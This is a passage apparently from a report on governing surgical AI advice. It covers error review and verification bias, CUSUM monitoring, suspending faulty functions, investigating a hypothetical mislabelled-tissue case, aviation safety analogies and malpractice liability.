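The reference standard is the later finding against which reviewers judge advice. It depends on the type of advice, and each has a weakness.

| Advice | Reference standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue is cancerous or benign | Pathology | Covers only tissue that the surgeon removed |
| Where to drill or place an implant | Scan after the operation | Shows where the hole went, but not whether another position would have been better |
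| Which structure is a duct, nerve or artery | Expert review of the video | Experts disagree |
| Force at the instrument's tip | Test against a known load | Doesn't show how much force the tissue could bear |

Hospitals will check anatomy overlays mainly by reviewing video. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, three experts scored incision lines from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal). The reliability of one expert's scores was 0.639, where 1 would mean that the scores differed only because the lines did. Averaging all three experts' scores raised it to 0.841. One reviewer's score for a single case is therefore not very reliable, and the measured error rate may change when a hospital replaces its reviewer, even if the software performs as before.

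Reviewers shouldn't know how the patient fared. *Surgery is Thinking* warns of hindsight bias, because a duct nobody could distinguish during the operation may look obvious to someone who knows the surgeon cut it.

Two surgeons who each watch 200 ten-minute clips a year will together spend about 67 hours watching. Software can reduce this time by finding the moment when the operating surgeon divides the duct, but Cosma and colleagues report that a person still has to confirm that it chose the right clip.

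### How advice can hide its own errors

When surgeons follow the software's advice, the hospital can lose the evidence it needs to judge that advice. Suppose software assesses 100 patches of tissue and labels 30 as suspicious. The surgeons remove those 30, and pathologists find cancer in 27. The surgeons leave the other 70 in place, and seven of them also contain cancer. The hospital's data would show that 90% of the patches labelled suspicious were cancerous and would include no missed cancers, although the software missed seven of 34. If it began to miss twice as many, the pathology results might look no different.

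Good advice can also look wrong when it prevents the harm it predicted. If a surgeon changes course after a warning about an artery and no bleeding follows, someone who looks only at the outcome may count the warning as a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines this problem in software that predicts a patient's risk. Doctors treat the patients it flags, the treatment prevents some of the predicted events, and the predictions then seem less accurate than they are. The paper shows that a hospital can still detect a decline in accuracy if the distortion stays constant over time, or if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same risk without treatment. Neither condition is certain to hold in surgery, where surgeons may trust an overlay more each month.

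When the robot identifies an artery, video or a scan can show whether the artery was there, whatever the surgeon did next, so reviewers should judge that advice by the anatomy and not by the patient's outcome. For tissue left in the body, the hospital can follow patients with later scans, although a missed cancer may take years to appear. The hospital could also hide the advice from the surgeon in a small random share of operations, with patients' consent, but this would be hard to justify for a warning already known to prevent injuries.

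### Why reviewing overrides isn't enough

If a hospital short of reviewers checks only the advice that surgeons rejected, it will miss the errors that surgeons followed, which are the ones most likely to hurt patients. At the rates in the gallbladder overlay experiment, reviewers would check 239 of every 1,000 pieces of advice and find 20 errors but miss 30.

The override rate is also a poor indicator of falling accuracy. If the share of wrong advice doubled from 5% to 10% and surgeons kept catching errors at the same rate, they would reject 247 pieces of advice per 1,000 instead of 239. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change, a hospital would need more than 40,000 advice events before it and as many after it.

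A random sample of the same size works better because it gives a fair estimate of the error rate. Reviewers would expect to find about 12 errors among 239 randomly chosen events. That is fewer than among the overrides, but it would put the error rate at about 5%, with a range of roughly 3% to 9%. The safety officer should draw the sample from a list of all operations in which the function was on, so that nobody can leave out an awkward case.

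The hospital can still review every override, since surgeons' objections help it find particular faults, but it then has to weight the results. If reviewers check all 239 overrides and a random tenth of the 761 pieces of advice that surgeons followed, they might find 20 errors in the first group and three in the second. Pooling the two groups gives 23 errors in 315 reviews, or 7.3%, which is too high. Each of the three errors in the second group represents about ten, so the right estimate is 50 errors in 1,000, or 5%.

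*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested this kind of correction in simulations of software that searches patient records. Ignoring the unequal chances of review produced substantial bias, and weighting removed nearly all of it. The surgical estimate would still be imprecise, because one more error in the smaller sample would raise it by a percentage point.

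### A control chart, step by step

A hospital that totals its errors once a year may take a long time to notice a decline in accuracy. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates a running score after every reviewed case. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) used simulations to show that the CUSUM detects changes better than a popular chart of surgical results that plots the running gap between expected and actual outcomes.

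Suppose the overlay gives one piece of advice per operation and has been wrong 5% of the time, and the committee wants to know if that rises to 10%. A wrong result is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%, so it adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. A right result is slightly less likely at 10%, so it subtracts 0.054. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the general rule, where *S* is the score and *W* is the amount to add:

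*S*(new) = the larger of 0 and *S*(old) + *W*

*W* = ln(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.693 if the advice was wrong

*W* = ln(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054 if the advice was right

The score can't fall below zero. If it could, a long run of good results would push it far below zero, and the chart would take longer to detect a later decline. The chart signals when the score reaches 3.

| Reviewed case | Result | Score |
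|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.693 |
| 3–7 | Five right | 0.423 |
| 8 | Wrong | 1.116 |
| 9–12 | Four right | 0.900 |
| 13 | Wrong | 1.593 |
| 14 | Wrong | 2.286 |
| 15–17 | Three right | 2.124 |
| 18 | Wrong | 2.817 |
| 19 | Right | 2.763 |
| 20 | Wrong | 3.456: signal |

This example signals quickly because six of the 20 results are wrong. By an exact calculation, a signal takes about 110 reviewed cases on average if the true error rate is 10%, and false alarms are nearly 1,300 cases apart on average if the rate is still 5%. The standard approximation gives lower figures, about 100 and 960, because it assumes that the score stops at exactly 3, when a wrong result usually carries it past 3, as in the last row.

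| Cases reviewed a year | Average time to detect a rise to 10% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 years 9 months | More than 30 years |
| 200 | 6 to 7 months | More than 6 years |
| 400 | 3 to 4 months | About 3 years |

These are averages, and some declines would take twice as long to detect. Slow reviews add to the delay, because reviewers must judge each case before it can be added to the chart.

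The delay before the chart signals puts patients at risk. If the overlay gives advice 1,000 times a year and reviewers check a random 200, about 550 pieces of advice will reach surgeons before the signal. At the higher error rate, about 27 more of these will be wrong than at the earlier rate, and surgeons would follow about 17 of those 27 if they acted as they did in the experiment.

On the standard approximation, lowering the chart's limit from 3 to 2 would cut the wait for a signal from about 100 cases to 55, but false alarms would come nearly four times as often. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may start to ignore the chart.

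The chart also depends on the rates the committee chooses. If the error rate rose only to 7%, the chart would take about 310 reviewed cases to signal. It would signal just as often if the true rate had been 7% all along. The committee should therefore take the starting rate from its own silent trial and early reviews, using the same reviewers and definitions, and not from the manufacturer's brochure. The committee can also adjust the chart for difficulty, so that an error in a badly inflamed patient counts for less than one in an easy operation.

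Researchers have begun to apply these charts to clinical AI. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used one to track the share of cancers that software found, and the chart quickly detected lasting declines. But the test used 200 batches of 1,000 resampled cases, far more than any robotic surgery programme could review. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using a CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI system that grades other AI systems' work. It warns that a rise in disagreement may also come from a change in the patients or in the clinical system around the software.

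### Pooling results across hospitals

A hospital that reviews 40 cases a year can't detect a doubling of errors in a useful time alone. Ten such hospitals that pooled their cases would have 400 a year and could expect to detect the change in three to four months. Existing joint-replacement registries could serve as a model. *CGR-CUSUM* describes the Dutch Arthroplasty Register's interest in charting hip replacement failures at many hospitals at once, as they happen.

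Pooling works best when every hospital has the same problem, such as a faulty update. If the error rate doubled at only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled rate would rise from 5% to 5.5%, and the shared chart would be very slow to signal. Each hospital should therefore keep its own chart as well. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses that differences in patient numbers also matter when comparing hospitals, since a small hospital with no signal may have reviewed too few cases to detect a problem.

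Hospitals may not have to send patients' videos to a central registry. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* uses a computer simulation to test a federated approach for radiology AI, in which hospitals monitor the AI together while keeping their data on site. The simulation doesn't show that the approach would work with real hospitals and their different equipment.

### Checking groups of patients separately

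*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system can stay accurate overall while becoming less accurate in one hospital, device generation or patient group. Suppose one in five patients has moderate inflammation, and the overlay's error rate rises from 5% to 15% only in those patients. The overall rate would rise only to 7%, and detecting that rise on the main chart would take about 310 reviewed cases.

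A separate chart for patients with inflammation would need about 50 of them before it signalled, and a random sample would need about 250 cases to include that many. The hospital gains much more by reviewing extra patients from this group. If they made up half the reviewed cases, the chart would signal after about 100 reviews, but the safety officer would then have to weight the results when calculating the overall error rate.

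The PACS-AI platform reports accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and how staff took the scan. If a surgical hospital counted each case towards four charts instead of one, false alarms would come roughly four times as often, about every 19 months at 200 reviews a year. The committee should therefore choose only a few groups in advance, such as patients whom the manufacturer rarely included in its tests.

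### Signs that don't need outcome data

Automatic checks can detect some changes before reviewers have judged any cases. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes such checks on a system's input images and its results. For an overlay, software could track the brightness and sharpness of the picture, the average confidence, and how long the outline was missing in each operation. Suppose the outline vanished for more than a minute in 8 of 100 operations before the hospital bought new cameras and in 20 of 100 afterwards. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

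How useful these checks are depends on the kind of drift. Dolin and colleagues describe three kinds:

- **Covariate shift:** The inputs change but their meaning doesn't, as when new cameras give the picture a different colour.
- **Label shift:** The mix of true answers changes, as when a hospital starts to treat more patients with unusual duct anatomy.
- **Concept drift:** The same input now calls for a different answer, as when surgeons adopt a technique that requires a cut in another place.

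Automatic checks can easily catch the camera change, but they may miss the new technique because the pictures look the same even though the right answer has changed.

The inputs can change without the advice getting worse. Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data, and then for a fall in accuracy larger than a tolerance chosen in advance. If the first test detects a change, reviewers could check the next 30 operations instead of the usual sample before the committee decides whether to restrict the function.

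*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* suggests also monitoring override rates and response times. Surgeons who override advice less often or respond to it faster may be receiving better advice, or they may have stopped checking it. Only a review of randomly sampled cases can show which explanation is correct.

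## Overriding advice, suspending a function and investigating harm

Monitoring detects falling accuracy over months, but a surgeon who sees a doubtful label has seconds to decide whether to follow it. If the label was dangerous, the hospital may have to decide the same day whether other surgeons should keep seeing similar labels, and someone other than that surgeon should make this decision.

| Decision | Who takes it | Time available | What it affects |
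|---|---|---|---|
| Override a piece of advice | Operating surgeon | Seconds | One step of one operation |
| Switch the function off | Theatre team | A minute or two | The rest of that operation |
| Suspend the function | Automation safety officer or deputy | Minutes to hours | Every user in the hospital |

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) makes a similar distinction between people close to an automated system, such as a car's driver, and people further away, such as its designers and regulators. A surgeon can see that a label doesn't fit the anatomy, while the safety officer can see that the same error has appeared in several theatres. Neither has the other's information, so a surgeon shouldn't need permission to override advice, and the safety officer shouldn't need a surgeon's agreement to suspend a function.

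### Checking advice before an irreversible step

A surgeon who moves the camera on bad advice can move it back, but nobody can undo a cut through the wrong duct. Before acting on advice in a way that can't be reversed, the surgeon should confirm it by a method that doesn't depend on the same software:

- **Duct:** clear the surrounding tissue and confirm that only two structures enter the gallbladder.
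- **Suspicious tissue:** ask a pathologist to examine a sample during the operation.
- **Drilling point:** take an X-ray in theatre.
- **Hidden artery:** use a Doppler probe, which detects blood flow.

A surgeon cannot check the robot's advice by looking at the overlay again. The surgeon's agreement with a label is a weak check if they saw the label before forming a view.

The same rule should apply when a surgeon wants to ignore a warning. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who has already decided which duct is which, dismisses a correct software finding that contradicts this, and cuts the common bile duct. When the software's output conflicts with the surgeon's judgment just before an irreversible step, either could be wrong, so the surgeon should stop and check.

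If no check is possible, the surgeon can choose a step that leaves other options open, such as taking a small sample instead of removing an organ. During heavy bleeding there may be no time for any of this, and the surgeon has to act on judgement. Staff need to practise separately for a robot arm that physically stops at a boundary, because the surgeon can't override the stop without releasing the arm.

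### What a nurse or assistant should say

An assistant beside the patient may notice a conflict that the surgeon at the console has missed. In a useful warning, the speaker tells the surgeon to stop, then says what the software shows and what they themselves see. For example, the assistant might say, "Stop before you clip. The overlay marks this as the cystic duct, but I can see it carrying on towards the liver." A nurse who doesn't know the anatomy can still say, "Stop. The outline hasn't moved since you moved the camera."

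When someone calls a pause, the surgeon stops the instruments and answers aloud before continuing. The surgeon still makes the decision but can't refuse the pause, and the person who called it doesn't have to be right. If the display is faulty, the team switches it off and someone announces "overlay off", so that nobody takes an unmarked screen as a sign that the area is safe.

Theatre staff need practice at intervening when a robot's software fails. In one of George's imaginary hospitals, staff can't intervene effectively because they haven't been trained in how the software fails. A hospital could plant a frozen or misplaced overlay in a simulated operation and see who speaks up.

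### Why surgeons shouldn't have to justify every override in writing

Experience with medication alerts suggests that a committee would learn little from requiring a written reason for every override, a rule it might adopt partly to discourage careless ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals where doctors had to pick a reason from a menu. In 37.7% of cases they picked "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43.3% "physician approved override", which explains nothing. Of the few free-text entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC". Most of the overrides may still have been sensible, since pharmacists judged 244 of a sample of 307 appropriate.

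Asking for a reason that colleagues can read has more effect, but it may change the decision itself. In an American trial, clinicians had to record in the patient's notes why they were prescribing an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. Their prescribing rate fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, while the control group's fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, explains that the request signals to clinicians that prescribing isn't recommended.

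That signal is useful when the guideline is nearly always right. In theatre, surgeons would take it to mean that disagreeing with the robot needs an excuse. In the earlier example of 1,000 advice events, surgeons rejected 20 of 50 wrong pieces of advice. If having to write a reason deterred a third of all rejections, they would follow about 37 wrong pieces instead of 30. They would also follow 73 more correct ones, so the agreement figures would improve even though surgeons were catching fewer dangerous errors. We don't know how large the effect would be in surgery, because the trial tested prescribing, where a doctor has time to type.

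The reasons surgeons volunteer for overriding advice are still worth collecting. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* points out that comments can reveal malfunctions and alerts that appear at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. Reviewers can ask surgeons about the few important overrides they left unexplained.

### When to suspend a function, and how to restart it

The committee should agree on the triggers for suspending the function before anyone uses it. After an injury, a surgeon who likes the overlay and a manager who paid for it will both find reasons to delay suspension.

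| Trigger | Immediate action | Needed for restart |
|---|---|---|
| One severe event: wrong advice seriously harms a patient, or nearly does | Suspend for all users | A probable cause, a correction and a clean retest |
| A signal on the control chart | Suspend if the errors could cause serious injury; otherwise limit use to cases where the surgeon can easily check the advice | Extra reviews showing a false alarm or a corrected fault |
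| An update that the vendor didn't announce | Suspend on every robot that received it | The vendor's description of the change, then approval of the new version |
| Poor input, such as an outline missing for longer than a set limit | Switch off in that theatre; suspend if other robots have the same problem | A repair and a test on new recordings from that theatre |

Suspending a function after one severe event gives the hospital time to find out whether the error is likely to recur. The event may be bad luck, since even a good function will eventually contribute to one. But the alternative is to wait for the control chart, which in the earlier example took six to seven months to signal at 200 reviews a year.

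The safety officer or deputy can act alone on any of these triggers, without proof of the cause or the vendor's consent. Any member of a theatre team can ask for the function to be switched off during an operation they are working on. Only the committee can restart the function, and it should meet within a few days so that a precautionary suspension doesn't become permanent because nobody reviewed it. After a restart, the committee could repeat the limited release that came before approval.

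### The harm of withdrawing useful advice

If the advice was preventing harm, suspending it puts patients at risk. Suppose a hospital does ten keyhole bowel operations a week, and surgeons injure a ureter in 5 of every 1,000. In the trial by Ryu and colleagues, the overlay raised the share of surgeons who recognised a ureter injury in a difficult operation by about 23 percentage points. If the hospital's surgeons benefited as much, the overlay would help them recognise about one extra injury in every 900 operations. A two-week suspension covers 20 operations, so there is about a 2% chance that surgeons would miss an injury they would have recognised with the overlay.

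If a fault made the overlay dangerously wrong in 10% of operations, surgeons would see two dangerous labels over the same fortnight and follow about one, at the rate in the gallbladder experiment. Even if only one in ten of the labels they followed led to an injury, leaving the overlay on would be riskier than switching it off.

The balance changes if the suspension lasts several years, because without the overlay surgeons would miss about one injury every two years that it would have revealed. The committee can reduce this harm by suspending only the faulty part. It might keep the overlay for patients whom the fault doesn't affect, or remove a recommendation but still display the measurement it is based on.

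Surgeons who have come to rely on the advice may also perform worse without it than they did before they had it, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. In the first days of a suspension, a hospital could postpone difficult planned operations or have a senior colleague assist.

### The mislabelled tissue, with and without an audit trail

George's hypothetical case of the tissue wrongly labelled as possibly malignant ends before any investigation. Some invented details help show how a hospital could investigate it.

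The surgeon plans to remove the lung segment that contains a small tumour. At 11:06 the robot labels tissue outside that segment "probably malignant" and recommends removing the whole lobe, which is made up of several segments. The surgeon removes the lobe without asking for a rapid pathology test. Five days later, pathologists report that the labelled tissue was only inflamed. By then the patient has an air leak that needs a second operation.

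The safety officer suspends the function that day and stops any automatic deletion of the log. Staff copy the log, the software settings, and the video with and without the overlay. Engineers block updates to the robot because a new version could overwrite the one under investigation. The hospital tells the vendor in writing to keep its own data, and the pathology department keeps the tissue.

Everyone who was in theatre, including any vendor's representative, writes down what they remember before they watch the video. According to Reuters, Donna Fernihough's lawsuit over the TruDi system alleges that an Acclarent representative was observing the operation when an artery ruptured.

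Investigators then question the people involved. What they learn depends on the records.

| Question | With an audit trail | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| To the surgeon: what was your plan before the label appeared? | One segment, marked on the screen at 10:58 | One segment, from memory |
| To the surgeon: why didn't you ask for a pathology test? | The screen showed 91% confidence, and the saved image confirms it | The surgeon remembers a high figure |
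| To the hospital: who approved this function? | The committee approved version 4.0, on condition that surgeons get a pathology test before enlarging an operation | Nobody knows |
| To the hospital: which version was running? | Version 4.1, which installed itself nine days earlier | Version 4.2 is running now |
| To the vendor: how do the two versions label the saved image? | 4.0 gives "uncertain"; 4.1 gives "probably malignant" | There is no image to test |
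| To the pathologists: did you examine the labelled tissue? | Yes; the video shows where the sample came from | Probably |
| To the hospital: which other patients had this label? | 14 since the update, three of them wrongly | Nobody can search for them |

The investigators use the audit trail to find three causes. The vendor had lowered the software's confidence threshold for labelling tissue malignant, the hospital had left automatic installation on, and the surgeon had skipped a required check. The vendor corrects the threshold and the hospital turns off automatic installation. Surgeons practise with wrong labels that show high confidence, and the committee approves the corrected version only after a retest. Doctors also contact the other patients whose tissue was mislabelled.

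The log shows that the label came before the change of plan, but it can't show whether that change caused the air leak. Air leaks can also follow the removal of a single segment, so the patient might have had one anyway.

Without the audit trail, engineers will test the robot and find nothing wrong. The operation note will record suspicious tissue and the removal of a lobe. Investigators will probably conclude that the surgeon made an error of judgement. The hospital will remind surgeons to be careful, but the function will stay on with the same threshold. George calls this a "post hoc reconstruction of opaque decision processes" and argues that it disadvantages everyone involved, including the vendor, which could not prove that its software had worked correctly.

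### Telling the patient

The operating surgeon should speak to the patient as soon as the pathology result arrives, without waiting for the investigation to finish. In this case the surgeon could say: "The robot's software marked some tissue as probably cancer. I removed more of your lung because of that. The laboratory has found that the tissue wasn't cancer. We don't yet know why the software was wrong, and we have switched it off." The surgeon should apologise, explain the treatment for the air leak, and give a date for the next conversation.

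When explaining harm to a patient, it would be a mistake for the surgeon to blame the robot without mentioning their own decision to follow its advice, or to describe only "a complication" without mentioning the software. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a lack of transparency, or a harmful AI error, can permanently damage a patient's trust in the clinician, the technology and the health system.

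When the investigation ends, the patient should hear what it found and what the hospital has changed. Brown, Waugh and colleagues (2025), in *CORESS*, cite research by NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service. The research found that patients' most common reason for claiming was to prevent the same thing from happening to others. Compensation is a separate matter, and the surgeon shouldn't promise it or rule it out in these conversations.

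The hospital should also contact patients who had wrong labels but no apparent harm if the label affected their treatment or left false information in their records.

### Reporting near misses and joining the reports

If the surgeon in this case had asked for a pathology test, the wrong label would have been a near miss, and an investigation could have found the faulty update before it hurt anyone. But staff may not agree on what to report. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, notes that some clinicians regard a near miss as a breakdown and others as proof that the system works. Both views fit a wrong label that a surgeon catches, so the hospital could avoid the argument by defining a near miss as any wrong advice that could have caused serious harm if the surgeon had followed it.

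A report without details is easy to dismiss. Reuters describes a report to the FDA alleging that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound scans, mislabelled fetal body parts. The report mentioned no injury, and the manufacturer said it didn't indicate any safety issue. Saved images, the software version and a count of affected scans would have made it possible to check the allegation.

Clinical, engineering and vendor reports are easier to link if each includes the operation number, the robot's serial number, the software version and the time. Suppose a nurse reports that an outline flickered, an engineer records a new camera cable on robot 2, and the vendor finds that the software's average confidence on robot 2 fell from 90% to 78% that week. Together, these reports suggest that the cable is at fault, though any one of them might not prompt an investigation.

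The safety officer could match the reports every week and suspend the function if they point to a danger. This takes time, and AHRQ notes that some reporting systems receive more reports than they can analyse.

### What collision warnings can teach surgery

Aviation has a much stricter rule about automated advice. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a rule published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, requires pilots to obey immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. Seeing the other aircraft is not a reason to disregard the instruction, according to *SIB 2013-11R1*, a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency.

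The rule works because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one pilot climbs while the other descends. The CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that a pilot who ignores the instruction also makes the other aircraft's system less effective. The aviation journalist Learmount describes a Boeing 767 pilot who climbed, as the controller had ordered, despite the system's instruction to descend. The pilot of an approaching Airbus A319 obeyed an instruction to climb, and the aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

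Surgeons shouldn't obey a robot's advice the way pilots obey a collision-avoidance system. No second robot depends on the surgeon's response, and a surgeon can usually stop and look, which a pilot can't. The collision system also has a much narrower task. It only tells pilots to climb or descend, and only in response to aircraft that report their altitude. An anatomy overlay has to interpret tissue that varies from patient to patient, often through smoke or blood.

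Other parts of the aviation rules would transfer better. They settle in advance whose instruction prevails. The controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. When a fault or poor aircraft performance requires it, the crew can turn off the instructions but keep the traffic alerts, much as a hospital might withdraw a recommendation but keep the measurement. Under the CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot remains responsible throughout. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also recommends that airlines analyse the events pilots report, give the pilots feedback and use flight data to follow up.

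### What confidential reporting can teach surgery

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its pilots and a controller misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to NASA (2021). Similarly, if a hospital discovers a dangerous label and tells only its own surgeons, other hospitals don't get the warning.

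The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The aviation regulator asked NASA to run it because the regulator's power to punish pilots would discourage reports, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. They remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original.

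By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to fix a problem, so it depends on others to act on the alerts.

British surgery has had a scheme on this model since 2006, the Confidential Reporting System for Surgery (CORESS). Any member of a surgical team can report to it, and only the programme director knows who made the report. An advisory board discusses the anonymised case and publishes the lessons. CORESS maintains that staff report more when a scheme is clearly separate from their employer. Brown and colleagues list surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses, lawyers, lay people and human factors experts among the board's members. They list no software engineers, whom the board would need to assess a wrong label.

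Confidential reporting also suits some errors better than others. A pilot's account of a misunderstanding is useful without names or dates, but engineers can't trace a software fault without the version, the image and the time. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* found that ten of 12 reporting systems outside medicine were confidential and two were anonymous. For software errors, confidentiality is better than anonymity because analysts can go back to the reporter with questions. The hospital would keep the full log for its own investigation and send the national scheme a version that doesn't identify the patient or staff. CORESS doesn't replace official reporting, so a hospital would still have to make any report the law requires.

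## Who is legally liable when advice contributes to injury

A patient injured after a surgeon follows a robot's wrong advice might sue the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or all three. Courts have decided few cases about surgical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules on negligence and defective products. Many future disputes won't produce a public ruling, because most malpractice claims settle out of court.

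### Accountability, liability and blame

Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision or a system. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Blame is people's judgement about who was at fault, and whoever they blame may be neither accountable nor liable.

If errors in an overlay used for gallbladder surgery increase and nobody notices, the automation safety officer may have to explain the lapse to the oversight committee. The officer is accountable, but the hospital would normally pay any damages. The patient may blame the surgeon who cut the wrong duct, but a court may find that a careful surgeon would have done the same.

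Hospitals often leave responsibilities for AI vague. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of studies of hospital AI, separates legal liability from clinical responsibility, the hospital's governance duties and the vendor's obligations, and reports that all four were poorly specified. In one study, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses.

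### When following advice is negligent

To win a malpractice claim in the United States or Germany, a patient has to prove that the surgeon owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. A surgeon breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent surgeon in the same specialty would do in similar circumstances. American juries usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

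A surgeon who follows wrong advice isn't automatically negligent. A surgeon who clips a coloured duct without first clearing the tissue around it has skipped a check that careful surgeons make, and would be hard to defend. One who made the check and was still misled has a much better case. But Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software, on the grounds that doctors must verify critical information independently.

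AI could also raise the standard of care. *Surgery is Thinking* suggests that a court might once have excused a surgeon for mistaking one bile duct for another, but could find a breach if software could have helped and a reasonable surgeon would have used it. That argument is weak for now because no study has shown that gallbladder software reduces bile duct injuries.

Surgeons also risk liability over consent. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that if hospitals start to require certification for a particular AI tool, an uncertified surgeon who doesn't disclose this to the patient could be liable even after operating competently.

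### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

An injured patient who sues the surgeon can argue that the surgeon should have noticed the robot's advice was wrong, or should have followed it because it was right. Researchers have used invented cases and mock jurors to test how people judge the decision to follow or reject advice.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment and added German adults and doctors. Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy after her doctor consulted the hospital's AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

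| What the doctor did | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' ratings, but its other figures show that this should be about 6.07.)

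When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. These ratings don't support legal scholars' prediction that doctors would be safest if they gave standard care whatever the AI recommended. Every group gave its lowest rating to rejecting advice that matched standard care.

The differences are small, and even the lowest rating is above the middle of the scale. The final analysis left out nearly half of the American participants, who hadn't finished the survey or had failed attention checks. Each participant judged a single written case, without hearing experts or deliberating with other jurors.

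Two radiology experiments more closely resemble the case of a surgeon who ignores a correct warning about an artery. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. For a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

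These mock jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that was right, but not for agreeing with one that was wrong. If real juries think this way, fear of lawsuits will add to surgeons' automation bias and push them to accept labels they doubt. But the radiologists had failed to act, and jurors might be harsher on a surgeon who cut something because an AI recommended it.

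A surgeon may be able to reduce this penalty by making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. The second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, gave 282 people a similar case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be between 11 and 33 percentage points. A surgeon who marks the intended cut before turning on the overlay would have similar evidence of independent judgement.

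### Whom the public blames

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of *iRobotSurgeon*, an online survey that asked 2,191 people in 78 countries who was most responsible when robotic surgery went wrong. In one scenario, a robotic telescope gives the surgeon the wrong location for a blood vessel, and the vessel is cut. Although the surgeon had made every decision, 69.6% of respondents held the manufacturer most responsible.

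The wording probably contributed to this result, because the scenario states that the robot malfunctioned, whereas an overlay that mislabels a duct may be working as designed. The researchers also recruited people through social media and a paid survey site, so the sample doesn't represent any country's public. In another survey, which Leivaditis and colleagues describe, American doctors and members of the public most often held the clinician responsible for an error made with AI.

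Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* that people held a hospital more responsible for harm when AI was involved than when a doctor had acted alone, and were more likely to say they would complain or sue. The reaction was milder when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI.

### What a hospital can be liable for

A hospital usually answers for its employees' negligence. Many American surgeons work for private practices instead, so a patient may have to show that the hospital itself was careless. Hashimoto and colleagues list several ways this could happen, including using a system that nobody has approved for the clinical purpose, skipping necessary updates and keeping a system that performs poorly. With a bile duct overlay, the claims might look like this:

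| Alleged failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Selection | The committee approved the overlay without asking which patients the manufacturer had left out of its tests |
| Training | Surgeons learned the controls but not the known errors |
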